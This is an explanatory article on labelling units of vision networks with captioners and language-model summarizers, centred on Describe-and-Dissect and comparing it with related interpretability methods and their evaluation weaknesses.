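# Labelling the units of vision networks with an image captioner and a language-model summarizer

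## What is being labelled, and how the pipeline runs

A vision network is a program that turns an image, given as a grid of pixel values, into an output such as "German shepherd" or "kitchen" through a series of layers. Most of the networks in this literature are convolutional. Each layer of a convolutional network has between a few dozen and a few thousand small filters. Each filter slides across the layer's input and produces a grid of numbers called an activation map, with high values where the local patch matches the filter's weights and low values where it does not. A unit is one filter together with its activation map, though many authors call it a "neuron" or "channel".

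Training adjusts all of a network's weights together until its answers are good, without specifying what each unit should respond to, so researchers have to find that out afterwards. Some units respond to something easy to name. For example, *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) shows a unit that responds to table lamps, in a network trained only to tell kinds of places apart. "Table lamps" is a label for that unit. A mid-sized network has several thousand units, so labelling them by eye is slow.

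Bau and colleagues tested whether single units are better to label than mixtures of units, since a layer could just as well spread its information over mixtures. They took the 256 units in the fifth convolutional layer of AlexNet, an early image classifier, and replaced them with random mixtures of one another. The mixing was a rotation that later layers can undo exactly, so the network could still classify just as well. The number of distinct concepts that their method could match to a unit fell by 80%. In that layer at least, individual units therefore carry more nameable content than arbitrary mixtures do. The test doesn't show how many units have a useful label.

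*Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models* (Bai, Iyer and colleagues, 2024) presents Describe-and-Dissect, a method for labelling units without fitting a new model. It passes the images that activate a unit most strongly through an image captioner, a language model and an image generator in turn. The journal version appeared in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2025.

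### From an activation map to a set of exemplars

The pipeline runs a large collection of images, called the probe set, through the network and records a unit's activation on each image. The images that activate the unit most strongly are its exemplars, and all of the pipeline's later output depends on them.

Sorting images by activation needs one number per image, and an activation map has many. Two ways of collapsing the map are common. For a map $A$ with $H$ rows and $W$ columns, the spatial mean is

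$$g_{\text{mean}}(A) = \frac{1}{HW}\sum_{i,j} A_{ij},$$

and the spatial maximum is simply the largest entry, $g_{\max}(A) = \max_{i,j} A_{ij}$. The choice looks like a technicality, but it can reverse the order of two images. Take a map of 7 by 7 cells. One image sets off a single cell at 20 and leaves the rest at zero, so its maximum is 20 and its mean about 0.4. A second image puts every cell at 2, so both its maximum and its mean are 2. By the maximum the first image is far ahead, and by the mean it is far behind.

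In *Neural Activation Patterns (NAPs)* (2022), Bäuerle, Jönsson and Ropinski interpret the maximum activation as the peak strength of a feature and the mean as the amount of it across the image. They warn that small but intense spots can distort a ranking by maximum. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (2022) adds that exemplars chosen by maximum can be harder to interpret, because only a small region of each may show what the unit responds to. *Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) recommends the mean for low-level concepts and the maximum, or the mean of the positive values only, for objects, because a texture or colour fills the frame while an object usually sits in one place.

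Describe-and-Dissect ranks images by the mean of a unit's activation map. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that using the maximum would select different images, and that papers in the field make this choice with little or no justification. To reduce the problem, they threshold the activation maps of the top images, draw boxes around the bright regions, and add the cropped regions to the probe set as new images. An object that filled a corner of the original then fills the frame, which can raise its mean activation. But the crops come only from images that already scored highly, so a photograph with one small region of high activation and a low mean may never be cropped.

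The probe set limits what anyone can find. Bai and colleagues use the validation images of ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes, together with Broden, the image collection behind Network Dissection. If a unit responds to something absent from those pictures, its exemplars will be the nearest substitutes, and the label will describe those instead.

Exemplars also cover only the top of a unit's activation range. In *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues (2022) define a unit's exemplars as all inputs that activate it above a threshold, but in practice they keep 15 images per unit. They acknowledge that these exemplars do not completely characterise what the unit does in the network. Bai and colleagues acknowledge the same limitation in their own method and know of no good remedy. A label from such a pipeline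 is best read as a description of what activates the unit most strongly, and it leaves out the middling activations.

### Labels from a fixed list

The first automatic methods picked labels from a predefined list. Network Dissection uses Broden, a dataset whose images are annotated pixel by pixel with hundreds of objects and scenes, plus parts, materials, textures and 11 colours. It keeps the top 0.5% of a unit's activations as a mask and labels the unit with the concept whose annotated pixels best overlap that mask. The overlap divided by the combined area must exceed 0.04.

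Bau and colleagues acknowledge that a unit will score badly if it matches an understandable concept missing from Broden. Their human ratings support this. At AlexNet's highest convolutional layer, raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of the labels people had written. At the lowest layer, where Broden's colours and textures were often a poor fit, they accepted 37% and 82%, respectively. A wrong label can still be close, as when the method returned "crosswalk" for a unit that a person had labelled "horizontal lines".

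*CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022) removed the need for annotated pixels. It uses CLIP, an OpenAI model that measures how well a text fits an image, to score 20,000 common English words against every probe image. It then labels each unit with the word whose scores across those images best match the unit's activations.

The list still limits what the label can be. Oikarinen and Weng tested this on the final layer of ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, where the right answer is known because each unit stands for one ImageNet class. They measured the similarity between the label and the class name, where 1 means identical. The score was 0.42 with a list of 3,000 words, 0.53 with 20,000 words, and 0.97 with the ImageNet class names themselves. That last kind of list isn't available for hidden units, which have no known class names. The probe set also mattered. With the 20,000-word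 list, switching to CIFAR-100, a collection of tiny photographs, lowered the score to 0.37.

A longer list helps only with things that one word can name. Hernandez and colleagues describe a unit that activates on patches of grass near animals but not on grass without animals nearby, which no single word describes. They trained a decoder named MILAN to write descriptions of units, training it on people's annotations of the exemplars of some 20,000 units.

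### One unit from start to finish

Describe-and-Dissect is designed to label units with free-form phrases, as MILAN does, but without collecting annotations. Bai and colleagues illustrate the method with a unit whose final label is "Swimming Shark", and this section uses the same unit to explain each stage. The captions and rejected labels below are made up, but the settings are those of the published experiments.

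1. The network under study processes the whole probe set, and the spatial mean of the unit's activation map gives each image a score. The top images yield crops, the crops go through the network as well, and the highest scorers among originals and crops become the exemplars.
2. BLIP, the captioner, produces one sentence for each exemplar, looking at one image at a time. The sentences might be "a shark swimming in the ocean", "a large fish in blue water" and so on. From here until the fourth stage the pipeline works on text alone.
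3. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the summarizer, strips the captions of needless detail and condenses what most of them have in common into short phrases. It returns five of these candidate labels: perhaps "Swimming Shark", "Blue Water", "Ocean Wildlife", "Large Fish" and "Underwater Scenes".
4. Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model, generates ten pictures for each candidate, 50 synthetic images in all.
5. The 50 pictures go through the original network. In the ranking stage a formula rewards candidates whose pictures activate the unit strongly, and also takes into account how closely those pictures resemble the exemplars. The top candidate becomes the label.

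The fourth and fifth stages address a weakness of the first three. If every shark in the probe set swims in blue water, neither the exemplars nor their captions can distinguish a shark unit from a blue-water unit. Newly generated pictures of blue water can, as long as the generator leaves out the shark. Bai and colleagues give this as their reason for generating new images instead of reusing the probe set. They also note that users can skip these two stages to save computation.

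The full procedure took about 38.8 seconds per unit on a Tesla V100 graphics card, without any tuning for speed. ResNet-50 has about 3,900 units in the five layers that researchers usually dissect, so labelling them all would take roughly 42 hours. Oikarinen and Weng report that their method, which gives each unit a dictionary word instead of a free-form phrase, labels five layers of the same network in four minutes. Even so, 42 hours of computing is little compared with the labour of annotating units by hand.

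The Describe-and-Dissect results with these settings depend on BLIP and Stable Diffusion, which date from 2022, and GPT-3.5 Turbo, which dates from 2023. Captioners and image generators have improved a great deal since, so a failure in the 2024 paper may not be a permanent limit of the design, depending on which stage caused it.

### What "training-free" means

Bai and colleagues call their method training-free, by which they mean only that they fit no new model. Anyone can apply the pipeline to a new network without gathering annotations first. CLIP-Dissect is training-free in the same sense, so the new part is combining this property with open-ended phrases.

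The method depends on three large models trained by other people, and on a smaller one, the version of CLIP that compares synthetic images with exemplars during ranking. BLIP was trained on images and captions gathered on the web, where people mostly write down what a picture is of. Stable Diffusion was trained on a subset of LAION-5B, a huge collection of web images with accompanying text. If it draws a correct label badly, that label may be ranked too low. The pipeline still relies on human descriptions, far more of them than MILAN's 60,000 annotations, but almost none were written to describe units.

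One advantage of this approach is that replacing BLIP with a better captioner takes a code change, whereas improving a trained decoder in the same way can mean collecting new annotations. Bai and colleagues accept that the quality of the borrowed models limits the quality of the labels, and that this limit should rise as the models improve.

Later groups have applied the design to brains. *LaVCa* (Matsuyama, Nishimoto and Takagi, 2025) captions voxels, the small blocks of tissue that an fMRI scanner measures, and *Letting the Neural Code Speak* (Lad, Franke and colleagues, 2026) describes single neurons in the visual cortex of macaques. Both first fit a model that predicts a voxel's or neuron's response to any image, then search a large image collection for the pictures with the highest predicted response. For the macaque neurons, the model is a deep network known as a digital twin. The predicted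 response is already a single number, so there is no need to choose between mean and maximum. Both systems keep the core sequence of top images, captions and a language model's summary, but neither chooses among five candidate labels.

### Two kinds of difficult unit

"Swimming Shark" is an easy case because the exemplars share one thing that has a name. Two kinds of unit do not fit this pattern.

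A polysemantic unit responds to several unrelated things. The standard example, from *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), is a unit in InceptionV1, a Google image classifier, that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Olah and colleagues optimised images to excite the unit and found separate triggers (cat eyes and whiskers, furry legs, and shiny car fronts) rather than a subtle common feature such as a pair of round shiny spots. Bai and colleagues use "polysemantic" more loosely, to include units with no clear concept at all. The narrower sense is more useful for judging labels, because a unit with three clear triggers has a correct description, while an unintelligible unit may have none. A summarizer asked to state what most captions share is likely to miss a three-part description.

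An abstract unit has a single trigger, which is a pattern, a spatial layout or a low-level property that no object name covers. Olah and colleagues describe high-low frequency detectors, which look for fine detail on one side of their field of view and blurry content on the other. These units seem to help the network find the edges of objects against an out-of-focus background. The photographs that activate such a unit could show almost anything with a blurred background, and a captioner is likely to name the object and leave out the blur.

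## Captioning the exemplars

The summarizer in Describe-and-Dissect receives captions of the exemplars, not the exemplars themselves. If no caption mentions the property that excites the unit, the summarizer can produce the correct label only by chance.

### Whole images and crops

Bai and colleagues feed the captioner a mixture of whole images and crops. To decide where to draw the boxes for the crops, they apply Otsu's method, a 1979 technique for splitting a picture into foreground and background, to the unit's activation map. The method tries each possible threshold $t$ and keeps the one that makes the two resulting groups of values as uniform as possible. In symbols, it minimises

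$$\sigma_w^2(t) = w_0(t)\,\sigma_0^2(t) + w_1(t)\,\sigma_1^2(t),$$

where $w_0$ and $w_1$ are the shares of values below and above the threshold, and $\sigma_0^2$ and $\sigma_1^2$ are the variances within the two groups.

Because the threshold adapts to each map, nobody has to choose one value for all units. But Otsu's method returns a threshold for almost any map, including one with no distinct bright region. If a unit responds evenly across the frame, as a colour unit might to a photograph of open sky, the position of the box is largely arbitrary.

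Neighbouring boxes can cover almost the same part of an image, so Bai and colleagues limit how far two boxes may overlap. The usual measure is the area that both boxes share divided by the total area they cover, which is 0 for boxes that don't touch and 1 for identical boxes. They give the limit as 4, which must be a mistake because no pair of boxes can exceed it. Code that used this value would discard no crops, so the exemplars could include several near-copies of one patch. Their captions would then agree regardless of what the unit responds to.

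The pipeline uses crops because a caption of a whole photograph includes the surroundings. Bai and colleagues tested the crops by running the pipeline without them. The project page for *Describe-and-Dissect* illustrates the result with neuron 475 in layer 3, where adding the crops removed candidate labels that described incidental parts of the pictures. The size of the benefit is unknown because the evidence is a set of examples without ratings.

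Bai and colleagues point out that FALCON, an earlier labelling method that relies on crops, tends to miss concepts that take up a whole scene. Their pipeline keeps both crops and whole images, which lets it pick up local and scene-wide concepts. They illustrate this choice with two units, neuron 64 in layer 1 and neuron 120 in layer 3. For neuron 64, crops lead to "blue" and whole images lead to "aquatic".

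For neuron 64, "blue" is probably closer than "aquatic" to what the filter detects. At the end of ResNet-50's first stage, each value in an activation map depends on a patch about 35 pixels wide, while the whole image is usually 224 pixels wide. A patch that small can be blue, but it seldom contains enough to identify a seascape. "Aquatic" describes the photographs with many blue patches. Whole images matter more in the later layers, where each value depends on much more of the picture.

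The pipeline compares crops and whole images by mean activation, so the kind of image that suits a unit doesn't have to be chosen in advance. A crop should score higher than the photograph it came from if the bright region is enough to excite the unit, and lower if the unit also needs the surroundings. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because enlarging a small crop to the network's usual input size makes its texture coarser, so a unit tuned to fine stripes may respond less to its own best patch.

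### What captions add and leave out

BLIP receives an image without the activation map, so it describes the picture with no information about which part or property excited the unit. Bai and colleagues warn that captioners tend to mention things that often accompany the real trigger but are irrelevant to the activation.

One of their failure cases is neuron 515 in layer 3 of ResNet-50. From the exemplars, they judge that it responds to something like animal ears. The label left out the ears and added "resting". Both errors seem to come from photo captions, which often describe what an animal is doing but seldom mention its ears.

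Captions also tend to name an object when the unit responds to a property of that object. In one experiment, Bai and colleagues used raw BLIP captions as candidate labels, and a unit whose exemplars share the colour orange was labelled "pile of oranges". The caption was accurate for the fourth exemplar but didn't fit the others.

The labels often capture colour but add scenery. When Bai and colleagues labelled ResNet-50 with CIFAR-100 as the probe set, units in the early layers received labels such as "yellow nature elements" and "blue-themed oceanic scenes". MILAN described the same units as "yellow objects" and "blue objects". The colours agree, and the nature and the ocean probably come from the captions.

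Bai and colleagues think their method probably cannot detect purely visual properties such as contrast and spatial arrangement, because it converts images into text before it looks for a label. Some units in the lower layers respond to such properties.

Some captions from BLIP and its successor, BLIP-2, also repeat a meaningless phrase over and over. Bai and colleagues found that such captions can lengthen the running time considerably, and they rely on the summarizer to clean up the captions before it looks for similarities. The summarizer can delete the repetition but cannot supply the missing description, so these exemplars contribute little or nothing to the label.

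### Replacing BLIP with other captioners

To find out whether full sentences matter, Bai and colleagues replaced BLIP with CLIP and the 20,000-word list from CLIP-Dissect. CLIP computes a vector $E(I)$ for each exemplar $I$ and a vector $L(t)$ for each word $t$. The exemplar's caption is then the single word whose vector fits best:

$$\text{caption}(I) = \arg\max_t \; L(t)\cdot E(I).$$

The rest of the pipeline stayed the same. They compared the two versions on ResNet-50's final layer by how closely the labels matched the class names. The scores were as follows.

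| Similarity to the class name | BLIP sentences | CLIP words |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP cosine | 0.7598 | 0.7583 |
| mpnet cosine | 0.4588 | 0.4465 |
| BERTScore | 0.8286 | 0.8262 |

The two cosine measures use a text model (CLIP's or mpnet) to turn the label and the class name into vectors, and equal 1 when the vectors point in the same direction. BERTScore compares the two texts word by word. Single words did almost as well as sentences on all three measures, with the largest drop, 2.7%, on mpnet.

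This near-parity is weak evidence about the middle layers. Most exemplars of a final-layer unit show the same kind of thing, which usually has a common name. If eight of ten one-word captions are "shark", the summarizer can easily label the unit. A middle-layer unit may respond to a relation, such as the grass near animals that Hernandez and colleagues describe. One-word captions for that unit could be "grass", "sheep", "cow" and "meadow", none of which expresses the relation.

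Bai and colleagues found that single words severely limit the labels in the intermediate layers. In some cases the summarizer could not identify what the words had in common, a problem that BLIP's sentences largely avoided. They show this with examples but report scores only for the final layer, where the pipeline is not needed.

Bai and colleagues also replaced BLIP with BLIP-2, which connects an existing image encoder to an existing language model through a small trained module. They used both captioners to label 50 random units from each of ResNet-50's four intermediate layers, then compared the two final labels for each unit. The average CLIP cosine similarity over the 200 units was 0.870, ranging from 0.848 in layer 2 to 0.891 in layer 4. They conclude that the pipeline isn't very sensitive to the choice of captioner.

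The 0.87 similarity is weaker support than it looks, because CLIP cosine is high for almost any two short phrases, related or not. In another of Bai and colleagues' tests, giving every unit the label "depictions" scored 0.786 against human annotations, above every real labelling method. Measured from that baseline, 0.87 is only about two fifths of the way to a perfect match. Scores from mpnet run much lower for unrelated phrases and might have separated the labels better, but Bai and colleagues left them out because they consider CLIP cosine the better indicator for generated phrases. The comparison also measures only whether the two captioners lead to the same label, and both could be wrong in the same way.

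In some early-layer examples, BLIP-2 missed low-level features that BLIP's captions had included, and the resulting candidate labels were vague or described incidental content. Bai and colleagues call this somewhat counter-intuitive because BLIP-2 is the newer model. Captioners may improve mainly at identifying the contents of a photograph, since that is what people want from captions. This helps with a unit that responds to sharks but may not help with one that responds to a colour or an edge. Bai and colleagues also tried GPT-4o in place of both BLIP and the summarizer, and for many units the labels were similar.

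### How much newer captioners report

Several groups have measured what the captions of newer models contain. Liu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *What Is a Good Caption?*, collected nearly 11,000 images and videos and annotated a single element in each, such as the colour of one object or the position of one object relative to another. They used a language model to check whether a caption included that element and, if so, described it correctly. They also asked the models about the same elements directly.

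| Element | Correct, out of all captions (%) | Correct, out of captions that include it (%) | Answered correctly when asked, but missing or wrong in the caption (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scene | 84.6 | 95.9 | 7.8 |
| Object category | 83.8 | 87.3 | 13.1 |
| Object colour | 64.7 | 88.0 | 26.6 |
| Spatial relation | 55.7 | 90.4 | 34.7 |
| Object number | 30.0 | 67.4 | 55.2 |

The last column gives the percentage of questions that GPT-4o answered correctly. Its captions leave out spatial relations in almost 40% of cases but rarely get them wrong. In any one caption, an omission probably harms the pipeline less than an error, but omissions add up because the summarizer looks for what most of the captions share.

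A rough calculation shows by how much. Suppose a unit has ten exemplars that all share one property, that each caption includes the property correctly with probability $p$, and that the captions are independent. The chance that a majority of the captions include it is

$$P = \sum_{k=6}^{10} \binom{10}{k} p^k (1-p)^{10-k}.$$

With GPT-4o's rates, this comes to about 99% for an object category, 74% for an object's colour and 52% for a spatial relation. Real captions aren't independent, because nearly all of them will mention a striking colour and almost none will mention a subtle one. The calculation still shows how a moderate gap between objects and spatial relations in single captions can become a large gap in labels.

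The last column of the table suggests a possible remedy. GPT-4o answered 79.5% of the questions about spatial relations correctly, but in about a third of those cases its caption had omitted or misstated the relation. Much of the loss therefore happens when the model writes the caption, after it has extracted the information from the image. Describe-and-Dissect passes each exemplar to BLIP without a question. Asking a modern model separate questions about colour, texture and layout might recover some of the details that such captions omit.

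A single long checklist doesn't seem to work, however. In *CaptionQA*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) had 24 models caption 657 images, then had a text-only model answer about 50 multiple-choice questions per image from the caption alone. One of their prompts listed the aspects the caption should cover, including colour and spatial relations. Compared with a prompt that asked for a long and detailed caption, the checklist lowered scores in 23 of 25 question categories, by 10.8% on average. Models tended to fill in the list with a few words under each heading.

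Caption length matters far more, up to a point. In the tests of Yang and colleagues, a request for a very short caption produced 21 words on average, and "Describe this image in detail" produced 317. The detailed captions scored about 34 points higher, but lengthening them to 471 words raised the score very little. Gemini 2.5 Pro, among the strongest models in the comparison, scored 90.1 with its longest captions and 54.5 with its shortest. Even 54.5 is inflated, because the scoring gives partial credit when the text-only model declines to answer, which is 0.30 on a question with four options.

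BLIP's captions are short too, so replacing it with a stronger model may help little if the captions stay short. But ten captions of 317 words give the summarizer over 3,000 words per unit, with many more details that match by chance. Lad and colleagues chose dense captions for their macaque neurons and checked them with a reconstruction test.

Even long captions leave out information that is in the image. Accuracy on the questions in *CaptionQA* was close to 98% when GPT-5 had the pictures, and about 9 percentage points lower when only its captions were available. On ordinary photographs the gap was 11.3 points for GPT-5 and 19.4 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Yang and colleagues attribute the gap on photographs and documents to missing spatial relations, fine-grained attributes and details of document structure. Both models date from 2025, and later ones may have narrowed the gap.

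Asking the captioner specifically for spatial layout helps only a little. *MindCube* (2025) tests spatial reasoning over several views of a scene, and one of its experiments replaces the images with captions. With brief captions, performance fell by 7.83% for RoboBrain-8B and by 12.91% for LLaVA-OneVision-7B. Prompting for detailed captions focused on the spatial relationships between objects made the drop slightly smaller. Combining several views is harder than anything a unit label requires, so these figures are better evidence of the direction of the loss than of its size.

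Texture has had less attention. Liu and colleagues have no category for it, and the closest attribute that Yang and colleagues list is material. *Asymmetric Idiosyncrasies in Multimodal Models* (2026) comes closer by counting the texture words in captions from three models. Gemini 1.5 Pro used the richest texture vocabulary, followed by Claude 3.5 Sonnet and then GPT-4o. For composition, Claude was well ahead of the other two in describing symmetry and guiding lines. A team labelling texture units might therefore choose a different captioner from a team interested in layout. But counting words doesn't show whether they are right. A caption that calls every surface "smooth" would score well on vocabulary and be useless for finding the unit that responds to smooth surfaces.

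Orientation is the largest gap. None of the twelve dimensions that Liu and colleagues score covers the direction of a pattern, such as whether stripes run vertically or diagonally. The closest dimension is camera angle, which every GPT-4o caption in their test included and a third of the captions got wrong. Many units in the early layers of vision networks respond to edges and stripes at particular angles, so a captioner that can't report direction reliably would give much the same captions to a unit for vertical stripes and a unit for diagonal ones.

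## Condensing captions into candidate labels

Captions of one unit's exemplars may seem to have little in common. For example, one might describe a dress and another a tractor. In Describe-and-Dissect, GPT-3.5 Turbo has to reduce such captions to candidate labels of at most five words. The ranking stage can only choose among these candidates, so if the summarizer leaves a property out of all five labels, no later stage can restore it.

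### The two prompts

In a separate call for each caption, Bai and colleagues prompt the language model to simplify the caption into one concise label that "deletes any unnecessary details". They then give the model the simplified captions together and ask for a label of one to five words that represents "most, not necessarily all" of the similarities between them.

Both prompts rule out full stops and quotation marks, which leaves a bare phrase that the pipeline can pass straight to the image generator. In the second prompt, Bai and colleagues also instruct the model not to simply repeat the descriptions, since a copied caption would fit only one exemplar.

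The instruction to delete unnecessary details has a larger effect. GPT-3.5 Turbo has to judge what is unnecessary from one caption alone, with no information about the unit. It will probably keep the main subject and cut the background, which works for a unit that responds to sharks but not for one that responds to backgrounds. For example, it would probably shorten "a bird on a branch against a blurry background" to "bird on a branch", removing the only clue that the unit is a high-low frequency detector.

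The five-word limit allows a simple relation, such as "grass near animals", but is too short for some polysemantic units. The InceptionV1 unit that Olah and colleagues describe would need the six-word label "cat faces, car fronts, cat legs".

The phrase "most, not necessarily all" keeps one bad caption or odd exemplar from spoiling the label. If the label had to fit every caption, a single mistake by BLIP could rule out the right answer.

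The second prompt requests one label, but the pipeline needs five candidates, so the second call presumably runs five times on the same captions. If so, a property that the captions barely mention is likely to be missing from all five candidates.

### Working through "red-themed scenes"

The second prompt also contains two worked examples, each with five captions and a label written by a person. The table below shows slightly shortened captions for one of these labels, "red-themed scenes", next to simplified versions like those the first call might return. The simplified versions are made up because Bai and colleagues give only the captions and the label.

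| Caption | Possible result of the first call | Dropped |
|---|---|---|
| A little girl in a red tractor with the word "sofy" on it | Girl in a red tractor | The word on the tractor |
| A toy car on a red ottoman in a play room | Toy car in a play room | The red ottoman |
| A red dress with silver studs and a silver belt | Red dress | The silver trim |
| A red Chevrolet Camaro at a car show | Red car | The make and the show |
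| A red spool of cable with the word "red" on it | Red cable spool | The word on the spool |

Most of these cuts are harmless, but the one in the second row removes the colour along with the ottoman, which is only what the toy car sits on. All five original captions mention red, but only four of the simplified ones do.

The second call then drops the girl, the dress, the cable and the play room, and keeps red. But most of the captions, three of the five, also include a vehicle (the tractor, the toy car and the Camaro), so "vehicles" satisfies the instruction too. Red appears in all five original captions but in only four after the first call, so its lead over vehicles narrows and a candidate such as "red vehicles" becomes more likely.

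These small losses add up over a full set of exemplars. At GPT-4o's rate, the chance that most of ten captions include an object's colour was about 74%. If the first call then cut the colour from one in ten of the captions that include it, the chance would fall to 59%.

The other worked example has the label "multicolored textiles". Four of its captions describe purple, brown or beige backgrounds with various textures, and the fifth describes a white windmill with a red door. The label ignores the windmill, as the majority rule requires. It also goes beyond the captions, since only one mentions a fabric (linen) and the colours vary between pictures, not within any one background. The example therefore encourages the model to infer a theme that no single caption contains. Labelling a unit sometimes requires this, but it also makes it easier for the model to invent a theme.

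The worked examples may also affect the wording of the labels. When Bai and colleagues labelled ResNet-50 with CIFAR-100 as the probe set, half of the 14 labels they show for the first two layers contained "-themed", as in "green-themed imagery" and "blue-themed designs". GPT-3.5 Turbo may tend to use this wording anyway, but the prompt is the more obvious source. Both worked examples also concern colour and texture, which might bias the model towards those properties in other sets of captions. The labelling prompt in *AnyBottle* (2026) addresses a similar problem with a warning that examples elsewhere in the instructions are not evidence and must not influence the final label.

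### What summarizing adds

Bai and colleagues tested the summarizer by removing it and using BLIP's raw captions as candidates. Without it, the unit for the colour orange was labelled "pile of oranges". The ranking stage is poorly suited to catching this error, because pictures of piles of oranges contain a lot of orange and so probably excite the unit strongly. Only the summarizer compares the exemplars' captions, and that comparison shows that the fruit is incidental.

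The test has only a few examples, so it doesn't show how often the summarizer finds the right answer. *Explaining black box text modules in natural language with language models* (Singh, Hsu and colleagues, 2023) provides a better measure. Its method, SASC (Summarize and Score), labels any function that turns text into a number, such as a neuron in a language model or a model of an fMRI voxel's response to speech. SASC runs three-word phrases through the function and picks 30 at random from the 50 that score highest, which reduces its reliance on the very top phrases. It then prompts GPT-3 for their common theme to get five candidate labels. Because the inputs are already text, captioning errors can't affect the result.

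Singh and colleagues built 54 artificial functions that each respond to text about one known topic, such as physics or sports news. The summarizer alone identified the correct topic 75% of the time. Adding a scoring step, which generates new text from each candidate and measures the function's response, raised this to 88%.

They then added heavy random noise to the functions' responses, so that many of the top phrases had little to do with the topic. The summarizer alone fell to 46%, and the full method to 68%. A language model can find a shared topic fairly well in clean evidence, but does much worse when much of the evidence is irrelevant. Captions for a middle-layer unit in a vision network are probably closer to the noisy case, since they contain many incidental details.

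### Changing the language model

Bai and colleagues also tried GPT-4 Turbo and LLaMA2, Meta's openly available model, in place of GPT-3.5 Turbo. They labelled 26 units in ResNet-50's final layer with each version and compared the labels with the class names. The last column below gives their separate result for GPT-3.5 Turbo on the whole layer.

| Similarity to the class name | GPT-3.5 Turbo, 26 units | GPT-4 Turbo, 26 units | LLaMA2, 26 units | GPT-3.5 Turbo, all 1,000 units |
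|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP cosine | 0.6377 | 0.7607 | 0.7407 | 0.7598 |
| mpnet cosine | 0.1403 | 0.4506 | 0.4726 | 0.4588 |
| BERTScore | 0.8172 | 0.8340 | 0.8105 | 0.8286 |

They conclude that the other models significantly improve the labels on all metrics, but LLaMA2's BERTScore is lower than GPT-3.5 Turbo's. The small sample is a bigger problem. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 0.7598 on the whole layer, almost the same as GPT-4 Turbo on the 26 units, so the choice of units may explain much of the apparent gain.

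The 26 units also look unrepresentative. GPT-3.5 Turbo's labels for them had an mpnet score of 0.14, meaning they were almost unrelated to the class names, whereas its average over the layer was 0.46. A random sample of 26 would rarely be that far off. Bai and colleagues don't explain how they chose the units. If they chose units on which GPT-3.5 Turbo had done badly, the experiment shows that a better model can fix some failures, but not how much it would help on average. Running all three models on the full layer would measure the average improvement, though at the time GPT-4 Turbo cost 20 times as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo.

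Results from Singh and colleagues suggest that the choice of summarizer has a modest effect among capable models. Replacing GPT-3 with the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 changed accuracy from 88.3% to 87.0%, which is within the margin of error. Among four older GPT-3 models, the larger ones generally produced labels closer to the right answer. A weak summarizer makes the labels worse, but a 2023 model of moderate size seems to be good enough for finding a plain topic. Neither experiment tested the harder task of finding a visual property in captions that mostly describe objects.

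### What the majority rule deletes

The majority rule works poorly for polysemantic units. Suppose six of a unit's ten exemplars show cat faces and four show car fronts. A summarizer that follows the instruction will return "cat faces", or something broader such as "cats", and all five candidates can omit the cars.

The label is less predictable when the captions split evenly between two triggers. The model can join the two or use a broader phrase that covers both. Bai and colleagues note that their labels often join several concepts with "and", and they also tried returning several labels per unit.

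The same rule removes noise, but the summarizer can't reliably distinguish noise from a minor trigger. In a list of captions, the windmill among the textiles looks no different from a car front among the cat faces. Activation values might help, since an image that excites the unit much more strongly than the rest is unlikely to be an accident. But the second prompt contains only captions, so the summarizer can't give more weight to the strongest exemplars.

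The agent in *AnyBottle* receives the activation values of the top four exemplars and a summary of what they show. Its final prompt, taken from the earlier system OpenMAIA, calls for a list of all the concepts the unit responds to, joined by "OR". This keeps minor triggers but raises the risk of listing concepts that appear by chance, because one odd image is a quarter of the initial evidence. The agent can run experiments before it answers, which should remove some of these chance concepts.

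Hoang, Vu and Thai (2024), in *LLM-assisted Concept Discovery*, go the other way and remove the minority before any model writes a label. They start with the 50 images that activate a unit most strongly and use CLIP to turn each image $u$ into a vector $h(u)$. They then keep the 36 images that lie closest together. Formally, the chosen subset is

$$S^* = \arg\min_{|S|=36}\; \max_{u,v\in S} \lVert h(u)-h(v)\rVert_2,$$

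which makes the distance between the two least similar images as small as possible. They arrange the 36 images in a grid and prompt GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images, for the concept that they share.

Hoang and colleagues filter the images partly because GPT-4V often refused to answer when the images shared no single concept. For a polysemantic unit, the filter probably produces a clean label for one trigger and no information about the others. But a researcher can inspect the 14 discarded images or rerun the procedure on them, whereas Describe-and-Dissect applies its majority rule inside a language model and keeps no record of which captions were ignored.

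Which images pass the filter also depends on how CLIP measures similarity. Photographs of oranges, traffic cones and sunsets share a colour, but CLIP may place them far apart because they show different things. Such a filter could therefore discard good evidence for a colour unit.

### Generic labels and invented themes

Bai and colleagues report that the pipeline gives generic labels to uninterpretable or polysemantic units, such as "patterned items" for neuron 193 in layer 3 of ResNet-50. The summarizer's instructions make this likely because the label has to fit most of the captions, and the easiest way to fit a mixed set is to use a broader word. The prompt doesn't penalise a label that would fit many other images equally well.

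Bai and colleagues wrote a different prompt for a network trained on satellite images, with instructions to focus on colours, textures and patterns and not to be vague. They don't report whether this wording would improve the labels for ordinary photographs.

Singh and colleagues found the same drift in text, where SASC returned labels that fit the evidence but were too broad. It returned "language" for a function that responds to ungrammatical sentences, and "negative language and criticism" for one that responds to derogatory text.

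They also compared SASC's labels with human-written labels for components of BERT, an older language model. One component had the human label "Unit exchange with parentheses", and SASC labelled it "names of places, people, or things", which is close to the definition of a noun. Text generated from either label excited the component slightly less than unrelated text did. SASC's labels scored higher than the human ones for 61% of the 31 components. The drift is therefore more a problem with some units than a general failure, and it seems to be worst for units that respond to the form of a text instead of its topic.

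One remedy is to give the language model a contrast set. Lad and colleagues collect captions for the 15 images with the highest responses and the 15 with the lowest, then ask Gemini 3.0 Pro which features distinguish the two sets. "Patterned items" would be a poor answer if half of the low-response images also had patterns. Describe-and-Dissect has no contrast set, but a developer could easily add one because the pipeline already has an activation for every image in the probe set.

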